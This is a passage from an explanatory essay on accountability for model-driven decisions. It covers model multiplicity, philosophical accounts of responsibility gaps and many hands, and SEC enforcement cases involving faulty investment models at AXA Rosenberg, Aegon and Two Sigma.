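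The instructions also changed the results. Bertran and colleagues told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, although *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions in four fields. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs of the same model with identical instructions and settings.

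Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, came closest to isolating the effect of one choice. They gave 150 AI agents six hypotheses and ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. For the hypothesis about the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variance in these estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, but when a fund's price rises, the dollar value of trading grows faster than the number of shares traded.

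For the other five hypotheses, the most influential choice explained between 14 and 88 per cent of the variance, so a single choice does not always dominate. When the agents reviewed each other's reports, the spread barely changed. It shrank considerably after they saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation.

### Equally accurate models, different people

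Analytic choices that change an estimate in research can change what happens to a particular person in lending or hiring. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) is named for the situation in which equally accurate models differ in their internal workings or predictions. Once a team has decided what to predict, every further choice can lead to a different model with equivalent accuracy. These choices include the inputs, the training records, the type of model and even the random numbers from which training starts.

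Suppose a bank tests two yes-or-no models, A and B, on 1,000 past applicants. Each model misclassifies 200 of them, including 120 whom both misclassify.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Models A and B are each 80 per cent accurate, so each makes 200 mistakes on the same 1,000 people. When both are wrong about someone, they give the same answer, because there are only two possible answers. They therefore disagree only about the 160 people whom just one model gets wrong, 80 for each model. Whoever picks the model decides those 160 cases. Switching from A to B leaves the number of mistakes at 200 but moves 80 of them to different people.

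Two such models with *e* errors each, *s* of them shared, disagree about 2(*e* − *s*) people. With 200 errors each, they could disagree about anywhere between 0 and 400 people, with no change in either model's accuracy. Finding the actual number requires comparing their predictions person by person. The bank can do this for new applicants before it knows who will repay, because it doesn't need to know which model is right to see where they disagree. A data scientist who trains one model, sees 80 per cent accuracy and stops has also settled those cases, but without seeing that an equally accurate model would decide them differently.

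How often models disagree varies in practice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They found that similarly accurate models did not necessarily disagree severely about individuals, and could agree far more than the theoretical worst case suggests. For cases where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces. This favours the prisoner, but a bank that used the same rule would approve more loans that go unpaid.

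In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that suppliers of high-risk AI systems in the EU should train several models of similar accuracy and measure how much they disagree about each person. The supplier would make the results available to the organisation using the system, which could then judge whether the output for that person was reliable enough to act on.

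### Is this just professional judgement?

A data scientist might reply that choosing between defensible methods is ordinary professional work, just as two competent engineers may design different bridges without having to justify every detail. Black and colleagues summarise related arguments that legal scholars have made about models. Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a company choose one model over an equally accurate alternative. Creel and Hellman consider arbitrary decisions a problem only when the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere, for example because every lender uses it. An applicant whom model A wrongly refuses can still apply to another bank if it uses model B.

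These are good reasons not to blame someone for choosing A. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires an explanation even from people who did nothing wrong, and nobody can explain a choice they didn't know they were making. Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which someone makes without thought and perhaps without realising there was a choice. A bank that held a lottery for the 160 disputed cases could give its reasons for doing so, but one that didn't know about model B could only point to its accuracy figure, which would be the same if it had used B. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that US credit law requires lenders to justify their decisions, and that this may be harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

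The person who gives final approval will struggle to spot choices that could change the outcome, because a finished analysis usually shows only the path its authors took. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list alternative methods for ten published management, finance and economics studies, discard those they judged invalid, and run the rest. The published papers mostly did not mention the choices most capable of overturning their conclusions. In five of the ten, the authors explicitly claimed that a result was robust, but the paper's own data did not support the claim. An AI agent decided which alternatives were valid, and a human expert might disagree with some of those decisions.

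Written records of a method can keep later analyses close to the original result. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card experiment and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's answer, and the choices the team had left unrecorded did not change the conclusion. But a standard checklist would miss some choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the AI analyses in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit a fixed list of categories, and in one example an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion.

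Nobody could write down and defend every small decision in a project, and most of them probably don't matter. A team can find many of the ones that matter by rerunning the analysis with reasonable alternatives and recording which ones change the result. This used to take more labour than most teams could spare, but Gao and Xiao's agents did it in hours, for tens of dollars per paper.

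## Why can it happen that nobody is answerable?

Rerunning an analysis can show which choices changed the result, but not who has to answer for them. In a large organisation, a different person may have made each choice, and each person may have a decent excuse. Thompson (1980) described this problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

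### Many hands and their excuses

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks it distorts the idea of responsibility to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody together, which are the usual responses. On this account, when a forum targets only the organisation, its members are all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson would rather examine individuals one at a time, and hold a person responsible if something they did or failed to do helped to cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People in organisations can offer excuses on each of these points, and Thompson thinks a forum should reject many of them.

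One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The analyst at Marta's bank might say that any colleague would have filled the blanks with zeros. That may be true, since people in organisations are often interchangeable. But if it excuses the analyst, it also excuses each colleague who might have done the same, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, leaving aside any other act that would have been enough to produce that outcome.

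Senior managers are more likely to plead ignorance. In Thompson's view, executives are answerable for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. They need not have foreseen the particular mistake. The head of consumer lending never saw the blank field, but could have expected that somebody with a deadline would fill gaps with whatever made the software run.

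Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that all their choices were unpleasant. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose those options but still has to answer for picking one.

Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. "Who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill?" may not lead to any individual, while "Who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well?" may. Likewise, no single person refused Marta, but the bank could find out who let an unchecked field into the training data.

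Thompson admits that this approach has a limit. Even after a forum has blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm may be far greater than all their faults combined. Leaving one field unchecked is a small lapse, even if the resulting model rejects thousands of people. Thompson proposes appointing overseers to look for defects in how the organisation works and get them fixed. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. The overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, but these can conflict because much of the knowledge comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation. Thompson concedes that the plan also adds more people, though their duties are more precisely defined.

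Sometimes nobody is held answerable because the forum prefers not to blame individuals. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report that deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that if it had listed bad actors, "it would have blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it made the report a poorer guide for future officials.

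### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She started from the idea that people deserve blame when they cause harm through a faulty action, and are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. When many people work on a system, it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Calling a failure a bug makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer draws attention away from the people who could answer for the harm, and ownership without liability lets a company profit from a product without paying for the damage it does. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, re-examined the four barriers for machine learning.

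Even in 1996, many people contributed to a piece of software. Often nobody in a company was responsible for all the development decisions, separate groups wrote separate parts, programs depended on other programs, and a fault could lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds models that one company trains and others adapt to their own purposes. Many people also contribute to such a model, and they design it for general use, but the harm occurs in a specific use they may never have considered. If they didn't say what the model was suitable for, they may be partly to blame.

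Programmers have long described bugs as unavoidable in any large system. But once a tool exists that would have caught an error, leaving the error in begins to look like negligence. Machine learning has made the excuse more plausible, because a statistical model makes mistakes even when everyone has done their job properly. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 per cent accurate in testing. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as an expected error. If its accuracy in use falls well below that, they can call the drop a bug, when the real cause may be poor testing or a change in the patients.

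Marta's bank could use the first of these excuses. Its test showed that the model would turn away about one good borrower in ten, so the bank could count Marta among them and investigate no further, even though the analyst's cleaning rule caused her refusal. An error rate shows how many mistakes to expect, but it cannot show that a particular mistake was unavoidable. The rate also depends on human decisions, such as the credit-risk manager's choice of a 20 per cent cut-off, and Cooper and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the system.

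Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part in the death but intended nothing. People may still blame mathematics, even if they would never blame a bullet. When Northpointe, a company that sold software for predicting reoffending, faced evidence that its tool was biased, it replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. The definitions are incompatible, but someone still had to decide which one the tool should satisfy. Developers can similarly blame chance, since changing the order of the training data can alter how well a model detects tumours, but a person still decided to put the model into use after a single training run.

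Unlike the other barriers, ownership without liability can arise even when everyone knows exactly who made the product. Suppliers disclaim responsibility for harm in their licences and terms of service, and cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to inspect the product. Some also blame the person operating the system. Under its contract, a bank that buys a credit score from a vendor may have no way to inspect the score and nobody to sue if it is wrong.

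### Machines that keep learning

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be blamed for what some machines do, even when every contributor is known and honest. The argument rests on two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must know the relevant facts about what they are doing, and they must have control, meaning they can decide freely and choose between suitable alternatives.

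With ordinary products, these conditions show who should be held responsible. An operating manual specifies how a machine behaves, so anyone who follows the manual is in control of the machine. Sometimes the instructions are common knowledge instead of being written down, as with a candle. If the candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

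Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The building's staff did nothing except switch the lift on. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learned by trial and error, and a system that learns this way has to make errors. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Matthias also thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic.

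Critics deny that learning machines create such a gap. One reply is that a manufacturer who cannot predict a particular delay can still predict that a lift learning by trial and error will sometimes strand people. The manufacturer could set a maximum waiting time, or warn buyers that there isn't one. Thompson was writing about executives rather than learning machines, but the same point applies: foreseeing the kind of mistake is enough for responsibility. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. Critics see it as the main issue, because somebody decided to sell the lift and somebody else decided to install it.

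Another of Matthias's examples supports the critics' position more than his own. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms, which can cause patients serious distress and expense. Matthias argues that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms, since the program's limitations were known beforehand. But the programmer chose this trade-off. It may well have been the right choice, but a patient or a health authority can still ask for the reasons.

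The argument also concerns who deserves blame, which is a narrower question than who must answer. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe compensation without being at fault. A building's owner may likewise have to explain the lift's behaviour to the tenants, and change it, without deserving blame for the delay. Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine fails in a way that no competent person could have foreseen. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with other accidents, and society can spread the cost through insurance or taxes.

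The model that refused Marta did not keep learning after the bank approved it, and anyone at the bank could have tested it on a self-employed applicant. The people involved lacked knowledge because they had not looked or had not told each other, so Matthias's theory does little to excuse them.

### A release that nobody supported

A group can also reach a decision that its members oppose, even if they all know the facts and vote honestly. Suppose a bank's rules let it release a model only if the data are sound and the method is valid. Three managers assess the model.

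| | Are the data sound? | Is the method valid? | Should the bank release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one and the bank releases the model. If they vote on the release itself, they reject it. The outcome depends on which question the chair puts to the vote.

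With a third condition, the bank can release a model against every manager's judgement. Suppose the model must also comply with lending law, and each of the three managers thinks a different condition has failed. Every condition still passes by two votes to one, so the bank releases a model that all three would have refused. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that nobody is responsible in such a case, because everyone opposed the outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a situation in which no individual is responsible for an outcome.

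Braham and van Hees don't think this particular void is real. They hold that people are responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and could have acted in a way that made that contribution less likely. Manager B could have voted against the data as well as the method, despite believing that the data were sound. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so B is responsible for not using it.

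This is less convincing for model approval than for politics. A manager who records sound data as unsound to block a release leaves a false record and sends the data team looking for a fault that doesn't exist. B could do better by asking for a vote on the release itself. But in the version with three conditions, the committee would then refuse unanimously even though a majority considered each condition met, and it could not give the developers any reason that most of its members accepted.

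Braham and van Hees go on to prove that this kind of difficulty is general. Their theorem covers any procedure with at least three possible outcomes, including a chain of separate decisions such as a pipeline. No such procedure can guarantee all three of the following:

- There is no dictator, meaning a person who can force any outcome whatever the others do.
- There are no voids, so at least one person is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
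- Responsibility is never fragmented, so everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

One example of fragmentation is a committee that is hiring an economist. Two of the candidates, Ben and Alice, are theorists, and the third, Charlie, is not. The votes are tied until the chair chooses Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. The vote for Alice also helped create the tie that led to a man being hired, but the member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because no other vote would have made it less likely. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every aspect of the result.

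Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids, and Marta's bank appears to have done the same. The risk manager can answer for the cut-off and the analyst for the zeros, but neither can answer for the refusal. The theorem establishes only that in any procedure without a dictator, some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation. It doesn't show how often this will happen.

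It also assumes that the people involved know the relevant facts, but in a pipeline they often don't. Braham and van Hees recognise a type of void that arises when everyone has a false but justified belief. They consider this unlikely in committees but are less confident about other settings. At the bank, the analyst may have believed that the data scientist would check the inputs, while the data scientist believed that the data had arrived clean. If the bank had given each of them good reason to think so, neither deserves much blame. The next question is whether the person who gave them those assurances does.

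### Measuring one person's part

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern calculate how responsible each contributor is for an outcome. An act scores 1 if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. For any other act that contributed, they count the fewest other things that would have had to be different for changing the act to change the outcome. If that number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Anything that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

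When a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. When the candidate wins by 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

The same people can therefore have different degrees of responsibility under different rules. Suppose that three reviewers all approve a faulty model.

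| Approvals needed for release | Other reviewers who would have to change their decision (*k*) | Each reviewer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1 |
| At least two | 1 | 1/2 |
| At least one | 2 | 1/3 |

If each reviewer could have stopped the release alone, each scores 1, and a fourth reviewer with the same power would not lower anyone's score, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total. On this measure, involving more people reduces each person's responsibility only when they can rely on others to produce the same result.

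The zero, the model's weight for time in a job, the cut-off and the officer's acceptance were all necessary for Marta's refusal, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a score of 1 and, like the simpler causal test, doesn't rank them. Suppose the bank had also recorded Marta's income wrongly, and either data error alone would have pushed her score above 20 per cent. Correcting only one would not have helped her, so the person behind each error could point to the other and say that their own made no difference. The measure gives each error 1/2, because it would have been decisive without the other.

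Their measure of blame also depends on what each person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought every rifle was equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

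The bank's analyst was uncertain about several things. The table gives invented estimates of how the zeros might affect a creditworthy self-employed applicant. It shows the analyst's view at the time, then the view they would have had after reading a specification that listed the model's inputs.

| Possible situation | Responsibility if true | Analyst's estimate | Estimate after reading the specification |
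|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the field | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| The zeros alone cause a wrongful refusal | 1 | 30% | 75% |
| The zeros and another error are each enough to cause it | 1/2 | 10% | 25% |
| Degree of blame | | 0.35 | 0.875 |

The analyst's degree of blame is 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.35 if a forum considers only what the analyst knew, and 0.875 if it decides the analyst should have read the specification. The calculation cannot determine which standard applies. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between the two standards with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what they knew, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that a competent doctor would have checked.

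The measure also agrees fairly well with how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether the outcome would otherwise have been different, or a model based on how far each player was from the right answer. But people also care about what is normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes this into account. At the bank, people might see an unusual cleaning rule as more of a cause than a loan officer's routine click, even though both score 1.

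The measure deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so it cannot determine moral guilt. It also requires someone to know all the relevant facts and how they fit together, which nobody at Marta's bank did. A regulator could calculate degrees of responsibility only after reconstructing the case, and keeping every record may not be enough for that. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, compares the logs of complex AI systems to the knotted cords of the Inca, which outlasted the people who could read them.

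### Can these obstacles be removed?

Cooper and colleagues think institutions can weaken all four barriers. They describe tracing harms through pre-trained models as a technical challenge that people can address, and they recommend audits at each stage of the pipeline and clearer standards of care. As a precedent, they point to the many computer scientists who traced discrimination by algorithms to biased data and developed methods to counter it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable property of statistics.

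In August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that it is not enough to treat these problems as obstacles, because some configurations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible until the configuration itself changes. They reason that being answerable is a status, like being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because an institution has to confer the position. Accountability likewise needs an actor whom institutions recognise as able to explain, accept judgement and face consequences, and some configurations contain no such actor.

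To find these configurations, they searched one database for publications on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable". They screened the 472 results, followed citations and kept 15 papers. They then analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 with a combined social and technical perspective. They sorted the material into nine categories containing 20 themes, and later rated how difficult each theme would be to resolve. The table groups their ratings.

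| What it would take | Number of themes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing measures | 3 | Several teams in one organisation share a decision and nobody owns it |
| Existing measures in some cases, new arrangements in others | 3 | Companies deflect blame through a product's default settings or its terms of service |
| New rules, incentives or institutions | 10 | Responsibility is spread across a chain of suppliers |
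| New arrangements if the law is unclear; impossible if no law applies | 1 | Regulation is vague, fragmented or missing |
| Impossible under any arrangement | 3 | An AI system cannot experience punishment |

These ratings bring the two views closer than the title *No One to Blame* suggests. Nguyen and colleagues consider the problem of many hands within one organisation fixable with existing tools, namely a clear allocation of responsibility and a way to track decisions. They also say people can resolve the four older barriers. If assigning an owner counts as changing the configuration, then "unachievable until the configuration changes" and "achievable once someone removes the obstacle" can describe the same situation. Even the rating for missing law is open to question, since a legislature can pass the law that is missing.

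The three themes that Nguyen and colleagues consider impossible to resolve all concern holding an AI system itself accountable. A system cannot feel remorse, and legal personhood would not make it able to suffer a sanction. That is a good reason not to make an AI system the accountable actor, but it does not mean that nobody can be accountable. One of the interviewees, a professor of computer science, said, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." You would sue its owner. Nguyen and colleagues accept that governments can make people liable regardless of fault, which they describe as relocating accountability or containing the problem. In Marta's case, the bank is a legal entity that a regulator can question and a court can fine, so it could have been answerable from the start.

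*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) disputes part of the claim about AI systems. The paper argues that software agents could explain their actions to other agents or people, prioritise goals for which they might face sanctions, and accept new plans when their conduct falls short. None of this requires remorse, and it could improve how a system behaves, though it would not compensate someone the system had harmed.

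The evidence behind the framework is also limited. One researcher coded all 27 transcripts, and the team relied on regular discussions instead of calculating whether another coder would have agreed. They argued that such statistics suit fixed codebooks, while theirs was still developing. This is reasonable for exploratory work, but readers cannot tell how much the 20 themes depend on one person's reading. The interviews came from a broader project on accountability, so the questions did not systematically cover every theme. The team also looked for papers about unaccountability, which gave them few chances to find cases where many people contributed and someone still answered for the result. They have so far applied the framework to only one AI agent, OpenClaw.

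The study is more useful for explaining why fixable problems persist. Twenty interview passages concerned professionals who did not know about ethical guidelines and industry standards for their work, or had no practical way to apply them, a theme absent from all 15 papers. Practitioners rarely mentioned companies that describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, a topic covered much more in the papers. Such descriptions can benefit the companies, since nobody expects much of an explanation for something beyond human control. One interviewee said that start-ups worry little about doing wrong because "the market usually cares about the large organizations".

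Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of fault, would change that calculation. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms to which many people contribute, because it moves the cost from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to find out which of its teams made the mistake. But it can also pay without disclosing what it finds, so Marta could be compensated without being told about the zero.

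## Who has been held to account when models failed?

When a regulator settles a case about a faulty model, it often publishes an account of who built the model, who found the fault and what they did next. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, has done so for AXA Rosenberg, Aegon and Two Sigma, which all used models to choose investments. All three settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the evidence. An Australian royal commission took evidence in public on a fourth case, the Robodebt scheme, which relied on a rule simple enough to check by hand.

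### An order to keep quiet

AXA Rosenberg managed money for pension funds and other large investors, using a model that picked investments largely without human involvement. Barr Rosenberg co-founded the business, wrote the original program and became chairman of the holding company, in which he owned or controlled a 21 per cent stake. One component of the model assessed companies' earnings and valuations, another assessed risks, and a third, the optimizer, balanced the two and recommended a portfolio.

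In April 2007 the group's research company introduced a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some risk figures reached the optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, which the code failed to convert. A risk of 2 per cent looks a hundred times smaller when it arrives as 0.02 instead of 2, so the optimizer gave too little weight to "common factor" risks, such as holding too much in one industry or country. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) found that nobody had independently checked the programmers' code. The company's simulations did not detect the error.

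An employee noticed the error in June 2009, while comparing the component with its planned replacement, and argued for fixing it immediately. An official refused, whom the SEC's first order called a "Senior Official". Seven months after that order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) identified him as Rosenberg. He had told the staff to keep quiet and leave the error alone until the replacement was ready. When the employee asked whether the group's chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no. The group's policy required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown of controls that could cost $100,000 or more.

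People inside and outside the firm were already asking about the model. Clients had complained of poor returns and too much exposure to particular industries, and a team in London was testing the model in response. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research staff admitted it existed. The investment committee approved a correction later that month, although some members didn't know there was an error to correct. At a board meeting in October, a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in late November, and clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners had arrived at the firm's offices.

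Consultants hired by the firm estimated that the error had cost 608 of its 1,421 client portfolios a total of $216.8 million. The SEC required the three companies in the group to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that they also agreed to pay $65 million to investors who had sued, subject to court approval. The article says the error went unfixed for five months. According to the SEC's more precise dates, the firm corrected its US portfolios after about three months and the rest by early November. The chief executive was not informed for five months. The assets the firm managed fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

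Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the investment industry, though he could later apply to return. He committed fraud by concealing the error and delaying its repair. The companies' offences included misleading clients and, for the research company, lacking adequate procedures for checking its code. The coding error therefore led to a sanction against a company, but the SEC charged neither programmer.

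A senior executive who knew about the error also avoided charges. The SEC (2012) later explained that this person had played a limited part in concealing it, had wanted the chief executive to be told, and had been the first to offer to cooperate. The SEC described its actions against the group and Rosenberg as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

The error went undetected for 26 months and continued for another three to five months after the employee discovered it. Clients lost $216.8 million in total, but the SEC did not calculate how much of that they lost during the concealment, so the total cannot be used to measure the harm Rosenberg did by keeping quiet.

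### One analyst and fifteen products

At AXA Rosenberg, the model's leading expert hid a fault from the people in charge. But those in charge at AEGON USA Investment Management, an American subsidiary of the Dutch insurer Aegon, had plenty of warning, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018).

In 2010 the firm asked an analyst to build models to divide investors' money between assets. The analyst had recently earned an MBA but had never managed a portfolio and had no formal training in financial modelling. The firm used the models for nine funds and six strategies for individual clients' accounts. Three sister companies under the Transamerica name oversaw or sold these products. They marketed the process as "emotionless" and "model-driven", and one of them told brokers that a quantitative strategy limited "the potential for human error".

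| When | Who knew | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2011 | Staff at a sister company | The analyst could easily make a mistake | The company sold the strategies without telling clients of the risk |
| Autumn 2011 | Internal auditors | Nobody was independently validating the models | Managers estimated a fix by 31 March 2012 and kept offering the products |
| Autumn 2011 | An employee in the risk department | A new fund would open before anyone had validated its model | Senior managers kept to the launch plan |
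| Around the launch | Colleagues reviewing that model | The fund's allocations did not add up to 100 per cent | The firm fixed the errors they found and looked no further until 2013 |
| Summer 2013 | The firm itself | The model had errors in "logic, methodology, and basic math" | The firm stopped using it in September and told neither investors nor the funds' trustees |
| March 2014 | Two sister companies | The firm had abandoned its models or was largely ignoring them | New fund documents mentioned that the funds "may" use a model |

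The firm eventually found more than fifty errors. In some places a formula used 1.77 where the analyst had meant 1.77 per cent, which made the figure a hundred times too large. A second person working through the spreadsheet could have caught this without special knowledge of finance. The programmers at AXA Rosenberg had made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. Aegon's parent company required its subsidiaries to test models before using them, but this one did not follow the policy. In November 2012, nearly eight months after the validation was expected to be finished, it launched two more funds based on the same untested model.

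Until March 2012, the documents available to investors listed a senior manager as the funds' sole portfolio manager, although the analyst ran the funds from day to day. The senior manager knew almost nothing about them. When he was asked to approve a description of how some of the portfolios worked, he forwarded the request to a colleague with the message "Help." The trustees approved one fund partly because they were comfortable with his involvement, and he discovered only afterwards that he was its named manager. He asked the firm to remove his name, but its chief investment officer refused.

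Two other employees later joined the list of managers. In June 2013 visitors from a sister company observed that these two seemed to have "zero impact" on the strategies, while the analyst was "operating on an island". The sister company did not tell the trustees. The next month Aegon's managers planned to acquaint the pair with the portfolios in case the SEC examined the firm.

The analyst described his role as small. In a 2012 podcast he said that the model handled the trades and allocations and that he did not have "override power", although it was his job to make sure the models were right. The named manager could not explain the decisions, and the analyst attributed them to software he had written.

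The trustees had a legal right to the information they needed to judge the firm's contract. In spring 2014 they asked for such information before renewing the contract, but the sister company that advised the funds did not tell them about the errors. The SEC treated this as a separate violation from misleading investors.

The four companies paid a total of $97.6 million, of which $36.3 million was penalties and the rest was income they had to give up, plus interest. The money went into a fund for investors, who each received a share based on the fees and commissions they had paid. The SEC gave no figure for how much the modelling errors had cost investors. NYU Law's database of enforcement cases records that the fund closed in June 2024, when about $4.6 million that the companies could not return to investors went to the US Treasury.

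The modelling errors were only part of that settlement. One fund had paid "dividends" that were partly investors' own capital. Several portfolios had an extra rule that could reduce their shareholdings below the advertised level, and investors were not properly told about it. One sister company had passed on an unrelated firm's inflated performance record.

Two executives settled separately, also without admitting or denying anything. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) states that Bradley Beman, the former global chief investment officer, did not take reasonable steps to make sure the funds' models worked as intended, and that he and Kevin Giles, the former director of new initiatives, both contributed to the firm's failure to set up proper compliance procedures for models. Beman paid $65,000 and Giles $25,000, together less than a tenth of one per cent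 of what the companies paid. The SEC Actions legal summary *Untested, Error Ridden Models Yield $97 Million SEC Settlement* adds that each agreed to a cease-and-desist order.

In both orders, the SEC described the executive as "a cause" of the firm's violations. As in Thompson's account, an executive could be held responsible without knowing that a particular formula was missing a percentage sign. The SEC announced no charges against the analyst, whose employment the firm had ended in August 2013.

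### Changes made after approval

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, combines the forecasts of many models to decide what to buy and sell. In January 2025 the SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that weak controls let modellers alter the parameters, or settings, of models already in use. The firm did not fix this until August 2023.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that Jian Wu, a modeller, secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the complaint, Wu had presented the models as sources of new forecasts, but after the changes they largely copied forecasts Wu's firm already had.

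Copying a forecast can do harm even if the forecast is good. If a firm gives equal weight to ten independent forecasts and someone secretly turns one into a copy of another, the copied forecast carries 20 per cent of the weight instead of 10, and the firm makes larger bets on it than it intended. Two Sigma's clients ended up with trades that differed in size, concentration and frequency from the firm's intended strategies.

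Some clients lost about $165 million as a result, and others gained more than $400 million. The firm repaid the losses. The gains did not cancel the harm, because they went to different clients. Since the gains were larger than the losses, the firm's total returns would have been a poor way to detect the problem.

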